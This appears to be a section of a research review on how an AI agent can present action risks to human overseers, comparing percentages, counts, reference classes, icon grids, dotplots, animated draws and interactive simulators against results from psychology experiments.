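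The dispute affects whether overseers can expect to find "2 in 100" easier to understand than "2%". A strong form of the evolutionary account predicts that they will, because it holds that counts of any kind help. If the benefit comes from nested sets or easier arithmetic, "2 in 100" should be no easier, because a single risk involves no second set and no calculation.

### Counts for a single risk

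Experiments that compare the two forms for a single risk mostly measure how large the risk seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the UK in the summer of 2020 about risks of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5. A risk seemed smallest as a percentage, larger as "*x* in 100", slightly larger again as "*x* in 1,000", and largest as "1 in *x*". Compared with the percentage, "1 in *x*" increased the perceived risk nearly three times as much as "*x* in 100" did. Most effects were small. Freeman and colleagues recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding a count out of 10,000 for balance, because the two forms shift people's impressions in opposite directions.

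*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* also reports that, in three of four scenarios, people thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies rather than percentages. The difference was larger for common side effects than for rare ones, so it may be slight for a 2% risk. But the stated risk was 0.1% for one medicine and 0.01% for another, and people could answer only in whole percentage points, so the experiment could not measure small differences for risks that low. People also rated their own risk well above the stated figure, which suggests that an overseer who reads "2%" may believe the risk is higher.

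Risks may seem greater when stated as counts partly because readers can picture the people involved more vividly than with an abstract percentage. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* cites an experiment in which people judged patients more dangerous after reading that ten of every 100 would commit a violent act than after reading of a 10% chance.

None of this shows that "2 in 100" gives overseers a more accurate belief than "2%". The count might help someone who treats 2% as practically never. But people who read small probabilities already tend to choose as if the probabilities were larger, and a count could add to that error. People's impressions of risk are also only loosely related to their decisions. Cao and colleagues have tested frequencies to show an AI's confidence, but the choice between the two forms for approving risky actions is still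 a guess.

### Numerators and "1 in X"

"20 in 1,000" can seem worse than "2 in 100", partly because people pay more attention to the numerator than to the denominator. Psychologists call this ratio bias or denominator neglect. It is most likely to mislead an overseer who compares two reports. If an agent reports that one plan fails in 2 of 100 runs and another in 15 of 1,000, the second plan is safer (1.5% versus 2%) but has the larger numerator. Using the same denominator in every report removes this problem. A denominator of 1,000 would allow whole numbers for risks down to 0.1%, though it might make every risk seem a little larger.

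Writing every risk as "1 in X" makes comparison even harder. "1 in 50" and "1 in 200" differ only in the denominator, where the larger number means the smaller risk. If the same risks are written as "20 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000", the larger number means the larger risk, as people expect. The immigration study also found that "1 in X" makes a proportion seem larger outside medicine, and suggests that a single case is easier to picture and to feel something about. An agent that switched between "2%" and "1 in 50" could therefore change an overseer's impression of a risk without changing its estimate.

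Stating the good outcome instead of the bad one can also change people's estimates of a risk. In the side-effect scenarios where frequencies raised estimates, describing who would suffer the side effect also raised them, compared with describing who wouldn't. "98 of 100 runs leave the records intact" will probably sound safer than "2 of 100 runs delete records", so a report could give both numbers.

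### A hundred cases like which?

A count also needs a reference class, the set of cases it describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, objects to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the reference class. The guide accepts "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", and accepts the same sentence with "10%" in place of the count. By this standard, naming the class matters more than choosing between a count and a percentage.

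"In 2 out of 100 runs like this one" doesn't specify which runs count as similar, and for an agent's action that can be hard to define. Suppose the agent's log contains 4,000 actions, and 20 of them (0.5%) caused harm. Of the 4,000, 500 were database clean-up scripts, and 10 of those (2%) caused harm. Twelve of the scripts touched the invoice table, and one of those (8%) caused harm. A new clean-up script that touches the invoice table belongs to all three classes. If the overseer checks actions whose risk is above 1%, they should let the script run if they go by the whole log, but check it if they go by either narrower class.

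This is the reference-class problem, and no formula solves it. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its failure rate is less certain. With one failure in twelve cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. The 500 clean-up scripts are probably the best class here, because they are similar enough to be relevant and numerous enough to give a usable rate.

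Past runs are useful because they happened under real conditions, but they don't help if the agent has never done anything similar, such as moving the company's data to a new provider. Developers can then create a reference class by running the action many times in a test environment. Every case in that class involves the action being assessed, though some actions, such as emailing a customer, are hard to simulate realistically.

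A class can also consist of the agent's own similar forecasts. Suppose the agent has given a risk of about 2% to 600 earlier actions of all kinds, and 24 of them caused harm. The overseer can then read its next "2%" as 4%. Such a class exists even for a new kind of action, because the actions are grouped by the risk the agent gave them. But if most of the 600 were routine, the agent may judge familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the overall record would not show this. The class also has to be large. Among 50 forecasts of 2%, the overseer would expect one failure if the agent were right and two if the true rate were 4%, and chance could easily explain that difference.

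Stating an estimate as a count can also make it look like an observed result. Weber and colleagues distinguish expected frequencies, which describe what should happen in the long run, from frequencies that someone has sampled. If the agent turns its own estimate into "2 in 100", that is an expected frequency, but an overseer could easily believe that someone had watched 100 runs. Real counts show how much evidence there is, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out, so an overseer learns more from "10 failures in 500 runs" than from "1 in 50". The 100 in a converted percentage does not show how much evidence is behind the estimate.

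A report on the clean-up script could therefore read "10 of this agent's 500 earlier clean-up scripts deleted needed records", which includes both the class and real counts. For the move to a new provider, it could read "The agent has never done this before and estimates a 2% risk. Of 600 earlier actions it rated at about 2%, 24 caused harm." The overseer should then start from 4%, the rate of harm in those earlier actions, and go higher if unfamiliar actions have tended to go wrong more often than the agent expected.

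## Icon grids, dot displays and animated draws

A report can also show a risk as a set of outcomes to count. An icon array uses a grid of symbols, a quantile dotplot uses stacked dots, and a hypothetical outcome plot animates possible results. People often read these displays more accurately than ordinary statistical charts. But the main experiments were about quantities such as waiting times, and a 2% chance of failure may not appear at all in a dotplot or an animation.

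### How to build each display

An agent could report the clean-up script's 2% risk with an icon array, a grid of 100 squares with two in red. A grid of that size can't show a risk below 1%. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues) cites a review of visual aids for health risks which found that icon arrays helped people assess risk more accurately. In the gamble experiments with pictographs, icons also brought choices based on descriptions closer to choices based on experience, which may or may not be an improvement.

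Icon arrays suit events that either happen or don't. Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot for quantities that can take many values, such as how long the script will lock the database. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the lock lasts *x* minutes or less. A common way to place *n* dots is at the values

*x*ᵢ = *F*⁻¹((*i* − ½)/*n*), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *n*.

With 20 dots, the leftmost marks the time by which the lock has a 2.5% chance of ending, the next marks the 7.5% point, and so on up to 97.5%. The program puts the dots on a time axis and stacks neighbouring ones in columns. Each dot stands for a probability of 1/*n*, here 5%, so if four dots lie beyond ten minutes, the lock has about a 20% chance of lasting longer than that. Because the dots mark evenly spaced probabilities instead of random draws, the same forecast always produces the same picture.

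A hypothetical outcome plot shows random draws from a distribution one after another, each as a frame on the same axes. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) describes the method. For the database lock, a bar might stand at four minutes, then six, then five. The viewer can count the frames in which the bar passes ten minutes, or just get an impression of how often it does.

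As with any list of random draws, sampling error limits how much the viewer can learn. Hullman and colleagues calculate that a viewer who counts perfectly over 100 frames would still have a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way when estimating a 66% chance.

When a single action can only succeed or fail, a dotplot has just two columns of dots and is effectively a rearranged icon array. The animation becomes a sequence of "records intact" and "records deleted", much like the cards that students drew one at a time in the experiment by Hau and colleagues. The gamble experiments are therefore more relevant to such an action than most research on charts.

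### Animated draws against error bars

Hullman and colleagues recruited 288 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them one of three displays of chemical concentrations in vials of sea water. One group saw error bars, which marked the average and the range that covered 95% of vials. Another saw violin plots, shapes whose width shows how common each value is. The third saw an animation that moved to a new vial every 0.4 seconds.

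Participants estimated how often one chemical exceeded a marked level, how often chemical B exceeded chemical A, and how often B was the largest of three. The table gives their average error in percentage points. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the error from answering 50% every time.

| Question | Right answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
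| B larger than A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| B larger than A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| B larger than A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| B larger than A, the two rising and falling together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| B the largest of three | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |
| One chemical above a level | 39% or 61% | 13 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| One chemical above a level | 12% or 88% | 14 | 11 | 14 | 38 |
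| One chemical above a level | 5% or 95% | 14 | 35 | 21 | 45 |
| One chemical above a level | about 0% or 100% | 6 | 6 | 9 | 50 |

Animation helped most when people had to compare two or three quantities. People who saw it were off by 9 to 14 percentage points on these questions, compared with 35 to 63 for the groups who saw static charts. But the static-chart groups mostly did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Many gave answers below 50% even though B had the higher average. Hullman and colleagues suspected a fault in their instructions but found none. They think that many people did not know how to make a good guess, and that some may have answered an easier question, such as how far apart the averages were. The gap is therefore partly due to how poorly people used the static charts.

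In one comparison, the static charts left out the correlation between A and B, which affects how often B is larger. B averaged 5 units more than A, and each had a standard deviation of 15. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is 15 × √2 = 21.2, and B is larger 59% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference is 15 × √(2 × 0.05) = 4.7, and B is larger 85% of the time. Error bars and violin plots look the same in both cases. An animation shows A and B together in each frame, so the viewer can see whether they rise and fall together. This could also help an overseer choose between two clean-up plans that both slow down when the database is busy.

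For a single quantity, animation had no consistent advantage. It did best when the right answer was 5% or 95%, but its average error was still 14 points, nearly three times a 5% risk. Even when a chemical almost never or almost always exceeded the level, people were off by 6 points, which is too large an error for an overseer to tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% risk. Viewers of the animation were also the worst at estimating the average of a highly variable chemical.

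Hullman and colleagues deliberately left out charts designed for the specific question being asked, such as a plot of the difference between B and A. They point out that the easiest display for any one question is the answer itself. If an overseer wants to know how likely a deletion is, a developer who can state the probability has little reason to make them estimate it from an animation. Draws are more useful for questions the developer didn't foresee.

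### Recognizing a trend

In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues used a task closer to interpreting evidence. Participants played a newspaper editor who sees the number of jobs added in each month of an imaginary year and decides whether the job market was growing or flat. The monthly figures varied so much that a flat market could look like a growing one. For reference, participants could look at displays of what each kind of market tends to produce, with either error bars or animated draws.

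The researchers measured the evidence in each chart as the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two kinds of market. They estimated how much evidence each person needed to be right about 75% of the time. The fifty people who used both displays needed 0.68 units less with the animation, so they could reach that accuracy with a likelihood ratio about five times smaller (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 15 times).

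Since error bars are hard to read, a second experiment compared the animation with a static chart of 50 sample lines. People who saw each animated line for 0.4 seconds again needed less evidence than the static group. At 0.1 seconds a line, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Much of the difference came from a minority of people, mostly in the static group, who could barely do the task. Animation may therefore help mainly by preventing serious misreadings. An overseer would face a similar task in deciding whether a log of recent errors looked more like a healthy agent's or a failing one's.

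### Uncertainty about the average and about the next outcome

Even an accurate chart can mislead if it shows the wrong kind of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely someone has estimated an average, and it shrinks as they collect more data. A 95% prediction interval shows where individual outcomes are likely to fall, and more data does not make those outcomes less variable. With a standard deviation *σ* and *n* measurements from a bell-shaped distribution, the two intervals extend about

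1.96 × *σ*/√*n* and 1.96 × *σ*

on either side of the average.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how people read the two intervals in an imaginary game where the player who slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder travels 100 metres on average and a special one 104 metres, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The special boulder beats the standard one 57% of the time, so renting it is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars.

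The charts summarized 1,000 slides of each boulder. A confidence interval extended about one metre on either side of the average, which made the special boulder look far better. A prediction interval extended 30 metres and overlapped heavily with the other boulder's. People who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder and offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals guessed 67% and offered 50. When the text beside the chart described both intervals, the offers moved only to 72 and 54.

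A second experiment added an animation of individual slides, and confidence intervals on an axis long enough to show how far slides vary. For the same small advantage, people who saw ordinary confidence intervals offered 88, compared with 70 for those who saw the longer axis, 52 for prediction intervals and 49 for the animation. When the true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 among those who saw ordinary confidence intervals.

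Hofman and colleagues found no significant difference between the animation and the prediction intervals in offers or estimated chances. The improvement seems to come from showing how much individual outcomes vary, which a still picture did as well as the animation. This matters for agents with a long record. After 1,000 runs, an agent might report that a script locks the database for 4 minutes on average, with a confidence interval from 3.9 to 4.1. An overseer could easily conclude that the next run won't last 10 minutes, although the interval doesn't rule that out.

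### Dotplots for catching a bus

Kay and colleagues developed quantile dotplots for phone apps that predict when a bus will arrive. In their experiment, 541 people, most of them users of one such app, estimated probabilities from dotplots with 20 or 100 dots, a smooth curve called a density plot, and a row of 50 stripes. For example, they might judge the chance that a bus would arrive within ten minutes while deciding whether to get coffee.

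People slightly overestimated probabilities with all four charts, which differed mainly in how consistent the estimates were. For a true probability of 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or the smooth curve, and 16 with stripes. Kay and colleagues suggest that people can recognize groups of up to about five dots without counting, but see 100 dots as a solid shape. The 20-dot plot was also the only chart on which more confident people tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak. People found it less attractive than the smooth curve.

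Better estimates are useful only if people act on them, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They had 408 people decide when to go to the bus stop, usually 40 times each. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for every minute watching television at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute waiting at the stop. The coins counted towards a real bonus. After each decision, people saw when the bus came and what they had earned.

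The researchers scored each decision by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best achievable average, so luck didn't affect the scores. By the last decision, people with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 lower than in the prediction-only group. People with 20-dot plots did nearly as well, as did people who saw a curve showing the chance that the bus had yet to arrive at each moment.

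Three other groups read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. The sentence worked nearly as well as 20 dots when that chance was 99% or 60%, but at 85% it was little better than giving no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues say this is because a single probability is inflexible. Someone on the way to an important meeting may want a 99% chance of catching the bus, while someone meeting friends may accept 85%. Both can use the same dotplot by counting to different dots. An agent that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" has the same weakness as the sentence.

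This advantage is smaller for the database script. A bus rider has to choose a time, and each possible time has its own probability, so one percentage leaves out most of what they need. An overseer has to choose whether to approve the script or check it, and if a failure always does the same damage, they need only one probability, which "2%" already gives them.

The bus riders also had useful feedback, because every decision produced an arrival time and a payoff. An overseer who approved 40 scripts, each with a 2% risk of failure, would have a 45% chance of never seeing one fail, so overseers would probably not improve as much with practice.

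Some people may not want to see the uncertainty. Five participants in the study by Kay and colleagues worried that if the app showed it to them, they would have to take responsibility for a wrong decision. An overseer could feel the same way about a report that shows a possible deletion, especially if their employer will later ask why they approved the action.

### The distance between averages as a shortcut

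People who look at a display of uncertainty often pay attention mainly to the middle of it. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, studied this with a game modelled on fantasy sports. Each chart showed how many points a team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for a better chance at a $3.17 million prize. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so buying was worthwhile only if the player raised that chance above

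0.50 + 1/3.17 = 81.5%.

Each of the 622 participants saw one type of display (intervals, density plots, 20-dot quantile plots or animated draws), both with and without a line marking the average. The amount of variation changed between charts while the axis stayed the same, so the distance between the averages was a misleading guide to how often the team would do better with the player. For example, if the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 5, the team does better with the player 84% of the time when the average gain is 5 points. If the standard deviation is 15, reaching the same 84% takes an average gain of 15 points, which puts the averages three times as far apart on the chart.

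Of the 442 people who gave a usable description of their method, 62% mentioned the distance between the two sets of scores but not how widely the scores varied. Only 8% mentioned judging the distance relative to the variation. Of 67 people who first saw lines marking the averages and relied on them, 44 still tried to estimate the averages by eye after the lines were removed. The lines made little difference to accuracy, probably because so many people were already looking at the middle of each set.

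Dotplots gave the best estimates, but the best displays for decisions were different.

| Display without marked averages | Average error in estimates |
|---|---|
| 20-dot quantile plot | 8.6 points |
| Density plot | 12.4 points |
| Animated draws | 14.0 points |
| Intervals | 14.8 points |

When scores varied little, people made the least biased decisions with density plots without a marked average or dotplots with one. When scores varied a lot, people bought the player too readily with every display. They were equally likely to buy or decline when the chance of winning was about 72%, but the price was justified only if the chance was at least 81.5%. Their decisions in this case were least biased with density plots and intervals, both without a marked average.

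Many people who estimated poorly still decided well. Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different shortcuts when they read the same chart for different purposes, much as the weight people give a probability when choosing can differ from their estimate of it. But the researchers paid participants for good decisions and not for good estimates, which could also explain some of the mismatch.

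The result for animated draws also seems to conflict with the sea-water experiment. Both tasks required the same kind of comparison, but in the fantasy sports game the animation was not reliably better than intervals. People who saw the animation were about as accurate as those in the sea-water experiment, while people who saw intervals did much better than those who had seen error bars in that experiment. Viewers could have counted how often the team scored more with the player, but only 19 of the 121 people who described how they used the animation did so. Together with the boulder game, this suggests that animation has a large advantage over static charts that people badly misread, but little over charts they can use.

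A report could reasonably state the average loss, since the cost-loss rule uses it. An average number of deleted records would be less helpful. If one run in 50 fails and each failure deletes 5,000 records, the average is 100 per run, which sounds like a small routine loss even though no run loses 100 records.

### A 2% failure in each display

Suppose the agent uses a 20-dot plot to show how many needed records the script will delete. There is a 98% chance that the number is zero. The rightmost dot marks the 97.5% point of the distribution, which is still zero, so all 20 dots sit above "none deleted". At a 3% risk, one dot would move to the other column and make the risk look like 5%. With dots placed this way, a failure appears only if its probability *p* satisfies

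*p* > 1/(2*n*).

A 20-dot display leaves out a failure with a probability below 2.5%, and a 50-dot display leaves out one below 1%. An animation can also miss a failure, by chance, if it doesn't appear in the frames a person watches. In the sea-water experiment, people watched a median of 89 frames per chart, which takes about 36 seconds.

| Display | 2% risk | 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100 icons | 2 red icons | Less than one icon |
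| Grid of 1,000 icons | 20 red icons | 5 red icons |
| 20-dot quantile plot | No dot | No dot |
| 50-dot quantile plot | 1 dot | No dot |
| 89 random frames (36 seconds) | No failure 17% of the time | No failure 64% of the time |

At this speed, a viewer would need about a minute to watch the 149 outcomes that give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens 2% of the time, and about four minutes to watch the 598 needed for a 0.5% failure. The animation in the fantasy sports game repeated the same 20 evenly spaced values every eight seconds, and a loop like that could leave out a 2% failure however long someone watched.

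These limits conflict with the advice to use few dots when failures are rare. The 20-dot plot gave the most consistent estimates of bus times, but most of those estimates concerned probabilities much larger than 2%, and a plot needs more than 20 dots to show a failure that rare. Adding dots may do little harm, since Kay and colleagues note that dots at the edge of a distribution are often easy to count even when there are 100 in total. Hullman and colleagues similarly expected very rare outcomes to stand out in an animation, but their results did not clearly support this.

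A 100-icon grid has neither problem at a 2% risk, because it always shows two red squares. The experiments with buses, boulders and sports teams don't show whether those squares lead to better decisions than "2%", because they all used continuous quantities and the right choice never depended on telling a 2% chance of failure from a 0.5% chance.

Dotplots could still help show how bad a failure would be, which is the part of the script's risk that does vary. A report could state the 2% chance of a deletion as a number, and below it use 20 dots to show how many hours of repair work a deletion could cause. Each dot would stand for 5% of failures, or 0.1% of all runs, so even an unusually long repair would be visible. The heading would have to read something like "If records are deleted, repairs could take this long". Without it, an overseer who saw 20 dots, all of them failures, might think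 the script was almost certain to fail.

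## Letting people run a simulation before they decide

An agent could give the overseer a simulator instead of a finished list or picture. Each click would produce another possible result of the clean-up script, and the program would keep a running tally. Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Communicating forecasts*, propose that forecasters give decision-makers such tools. They doubt that people understand what a forecast implies when they receive it as probabilities, but argue that people estimate frequencies well when feedback is plentiful and unbiased. For the script, that would mean hundreds of simulated runs, with deletions occurring as often as they really happen.

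### Kind experience and transparent description

In an earlier paper, *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) call experience "kind" if it is valid and "wicked" if it misleads. They call a description "transparent" if people understand it well. When the description is transparent and the experience is wicked, people do better with the description. Their experiments test the opposite case, where the description is hard to understand and the experience is kind.

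A simulator adds little when an overseer is told "There is a 2% chance of a deletion." That statement is about as clear as a description can be, and twenty random draws from that risk would often mislead, because two lists in three contain no deletion. A simulator could help more when a monitor flags an action, because the overseer then has to combine a base rate, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and most people do this badly. The simulator could draw flagged actions and show which were harmful. With the monitor described earlier, about nine of the first 60 would be harmful, and few overseers who saw this would still believe that a flag means a 90% risk.

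### Seven puzzles and a regression

The first experiment used seven well-known probability problems, including the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, though many people think it makes no difference. Over 60 simulated games, switching would win about 40, and the chance that it wins 30 or fewer is below 1%.

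Participants differed in how much statistics they knew, and each answered both with and without simulated outcomes. Hogarth and Soyer (2010) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, that this design let them compare different people as well as each person's two answers. After watching the simulated outcomes, even people who knew little statistics answered accurately, and many preferred this format.

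The improvement in accuracy is partly built into the method, because anyone who has watched 60 games can read the answer off the tally without understanding why switching works. But the experiment also shows that people trusted the tally enough to answer with it, even on problems known for misleading intuitions. That trust is encouraging if the simulator is right, but it could lead people to accept wrong answers from a faulty one.

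In Hogarth and Soyer's second experiment, people had to judge investments by interpreting a regression, a formula fitted to past data that predicts one quantity from another. Regressions are easy to misread because outcomes can vary widely around a precise formula. Suppose past runs show that a script locks the database for one minute per million rows, and that single runs vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. For ten million rows the formula predicts 10 minutes, but if the variation follows a bell curve, about one run in twenty will last more than 15. An overseer who entered "ten million" into a simulator would see those long runs. In the experiment, simulation again led people without statistical training to accurate answers.

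### Investors who try out their returns first

Accurate answers to puzzles don't guarantee better decisions. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) tested decisions by asking people to divide money between a risk-free fund and a risky one. Participants learned about the funds from numbers, by sampling possible returns, from a graph, or with a "risk tool" that combined all three. The five experiments each had between 39 and 362 participants, including German students and American online workers. People drew 14.5 returns on average. The computer then drew eight more and filled in the whole distribution at increasing speed.

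People who sampled returns or used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund. Those who used the tool also thought the fund was less risky, felt more confident in it and gave a lower chance of a loss. They recalled the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately than others did, were no less satisfied with their results, and took similar risks afterwards. *The role of experience sampling and graphical displays* (Haisley, Kaufmann and Weber, 2011), a working-paper version of the study, reports that tool users also underestimated the chance of a high gain, so inflated hopes of a large profit probably don't explain why they took more risk.

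In that research, different people used each format. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) had the same people choose before and after a simulation. They offered 105 students in Zurich five products, from a guaranteed 3.6% return to an unprotected share index that had returned an average of 8.2% a year. The students read about the index and chose a product. They then drew 30 yearly returns of the index and 20 of each product, 130 in all, and chose again.

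After the simulation, 35% of the students moved to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one. Four more experiments also put the description before the simulation, one of them adding a detailed bar chart to the description, and gave similar results. Across all five, 25% to 40% of people moved to a riskier product and 8% to 16% to a safer one. In two other experiments, people ran the simulation first and then read the description. Many still changed products after reading, but in no consistent direction. This makes it unlikely that people take more risk simply because they are choosing for the second time.

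### Whether the effect lasts and replicates

If simulation only teaches people sooner what they would soon learn from real results, its benefit is temporary. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?*, tested this with 551 German adults who made 14 investment decisions, one a day. Each day represented half a year, and participants saw their investment results after each one. One group had started with a written description and a bar chart, another with at least 50 simulated final outcomes, and a third with simulated paths showing the ups and downs along the way.

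At first, the two simulation groups put 52% and 50% of their money into shares, while the description group put in 44%. Among the 384 people who finished, the description group had caught up by about the seventh decision, and later differences were small and mostly not significant. Simulation did not change how much people traded or how they reacted to gains and losses.

An overseer would probably not catch up in the same way. The investors got an informative result every day, whereas an overseer gets little feedback when failures are rare. If a simulation left the overseer too relaxed or too worried, the next few approvals would do little to correct that error.

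A larger project did not find the original effect. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, rebuilt the four ways of learning, with feedback on the design from Kaufmann, and tested them on 3,804 people in the UK. In their first study, every group put between 50% and 55% of its money into shares on average, including a group that had used no tool. Perceived risk, confidence and estimates of the chance of a loss did not differ between the groups either. In two follow-up studies, clearer instructions, higher pay and a different response scale made no difference.

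Inattention is a poor explanation, since the participants responded sensibly to their gains and losses and the result held among the most attentive. Lejarraga and colleagues also found no convincing difference in pay or in the kind of people who took part. They suggest that the result may instead come from stating returns per quarter, which made the numbers look smaller than yearly returns, or from participants knowing that they would invest repeatedly. No one has tested either explanation separately. Developers can't rely on an effect that disappears after such minor changes.

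### Better understanding or neglected losses

When simulation leads people to take more risk, they may have been too afraid of losses and now see them correctly, or they may have stopped taking rare losses seriously, which would be dangerous in an overseer. Average risk-taking doesn't show which explanation is right. In the experiments by Kaufmann and Bradbury, the risky option also earned more on average, so taking more risk looked like an improvement in both cases.

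It can help to measure people's estimates of the rare loss specifically, rather than of losses in general. Bradbury and colleagues (2015) report such estimates from before the simulation and after the first 30 draws.

| Return on the index over a year | True chance | Median estimate after reading | Median estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 17% | 20% | 15% |
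| Loss of more than 20% | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 26% | 10% | 15% |

Bradbury and colleagues conclude that simulation improved understanding, and for most rows it did. The exception is the rarest loss. The typical student estimated its chance about correctly after reading, but at half the true value after sampling. Bad luck in the draws doesn't explain this, because more than half of the students should have seen at least three such losses in 30 draws, which is 10%. The average error for this loss still fell, from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points, probably because fewer students gave answers that were far too high. So the experiment contains evidence for both readings. People became less afraid of losses in general, which was right, but too relaxed about the large ones.

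Merely imagining outcomes has a similar effect. In *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, participants predicted where balls would land in a machine that scatters them. Those who pictured the balls falling gave higher estimates for the middle of the range and lower ones for the edges than those who did not. The effect weakened when participants imagined several different outcomes.

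A second measure is what people do when the risky option is the worse one. Lejarraga and colleagues built this into their second study by giving the shares a 2% chance each quarter of losing about 70% of their value. The average quarterly return then fell from 2.16% to

0.98 × 2.16% − 0.02 × 70% = 0.72%,

which is below the 0.83% from a safe deposit. People who had learned this from their tool should have held fewer shares than people in the first study, where shares were better. The table shows the average percentage of money in shares, both for people new to the task and for people who had already made 20 investments.

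| What people used before investing | New, shares better | New, shares worse | Experienced, shares better | Experienced, shares worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 50.5 | 47.3 | 50.3 | 40.4 |
| Graph of the distribution | 55.0 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| Simulated outcomes as numbers | 50.1 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| Risk tool | 53.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 48.4 |

People who read the description were the most cautious when caution was right. Among newcomers, those who had used the risk tool held 9 percentage points more in shares than those who had read the description, although the groups' first investments did not differ significantly. The study did not measure people's estimates of the chance of the crash, so it can't show whether they overlooked that risk or noticed it but gave it too little weight.

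The description also had an advantage unrelated to the crash, because it stated that £100 would grow to an expected £115.43 in shares and £117.91 in the deposit. This difference is almost impossible to learn from simulated returns. The averages differ by 0.11 percentage points a quarter, while the shares' returns have a standard deviation of 12.53, so it would take about 13,000 simulated quarters for the typical error of the average to shrink to the size of the difference. For the clean-up script, where a check is better by 10 units on average, the same calculation gives 196 runs.

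Kaufmann and Bradbury also asked whether people regretted their choices, and found no sign that they did. Regret would be a useful measure if enough people had suffered the rare loss, but in Bradbury's first experiment, only about ten of the 105 students would be expected to lose more than 20% in the draw that followed the simulation.

Simulating an option may also make it more attractive for reasons unrelated to risk. *Imagine Before You Decide* reports that, across six studies, people were slightly more likely to choose an option after imagining it. Bradbury's students sampled every product, but 50 of their 130 draws came from the index, the riskiest product on offer. An overseer who simulates running the script but never simulates checking it might likewise lean towards approval.

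Simulation can also make people more careful. In *After the virtual flood*, people who experienced a flood in virtual reality invested more in protection than a control group, and their investments had not fallen significantly four weeks later. Everyone in the virtual reality group saw the disaster, however rare it is in real life. Whether a simulation makes people more or less careful probably depends a good deal on how often it shows the bad outcome, so whoever builds it could push the overseer either way.

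### A number first, then samples

A report can combine the two forms, and Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Providing information for decision making*, treat such combinations as a separate method. The agent could state "There is a 2% chance that this script deletes records the company needs" and put a simulator underneath. The overseer could then compare the number with the threshold and use the simulator's draws to see what a deletion would destroy. The preprint *Communicating Risks More Comprehensively Using Simulated Experience* similarly argues that risk communication concentrates on probabilities and neglects other aspects of a risk that simulated experience can convey.

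Overseers can also use a simulator to answer questions that the agent didn't anticipate. Suppose again that the script fails half the time during backups and never otherwise. An overseer who switched backups off in the simulator would see the deletions stop, and might then schedule the script for another hour, which could take less work than a check.

The assistant should probably give the number before the person runs the simulation. Lejarraga and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to ignore a written warning if they had already seen a series of safe outcomes, but took it more seriously if they had not. An overseer who clicks through twenty clean runs before reading "2%" would be in the same position as the people who had already seen safe outcomes.

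People who read the number first may still estimate it less accurately after sampling. Bradbury's students had read that the index returned 8.2% a year on average. Their estimates of this figure were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points before sampling and 4.3 after 30 draws. Some of them had apparently replaced a correct number with a noisier impression of their own. The report should therefore keep "2%" on the screen while the simulator runs and when the overseer decides.

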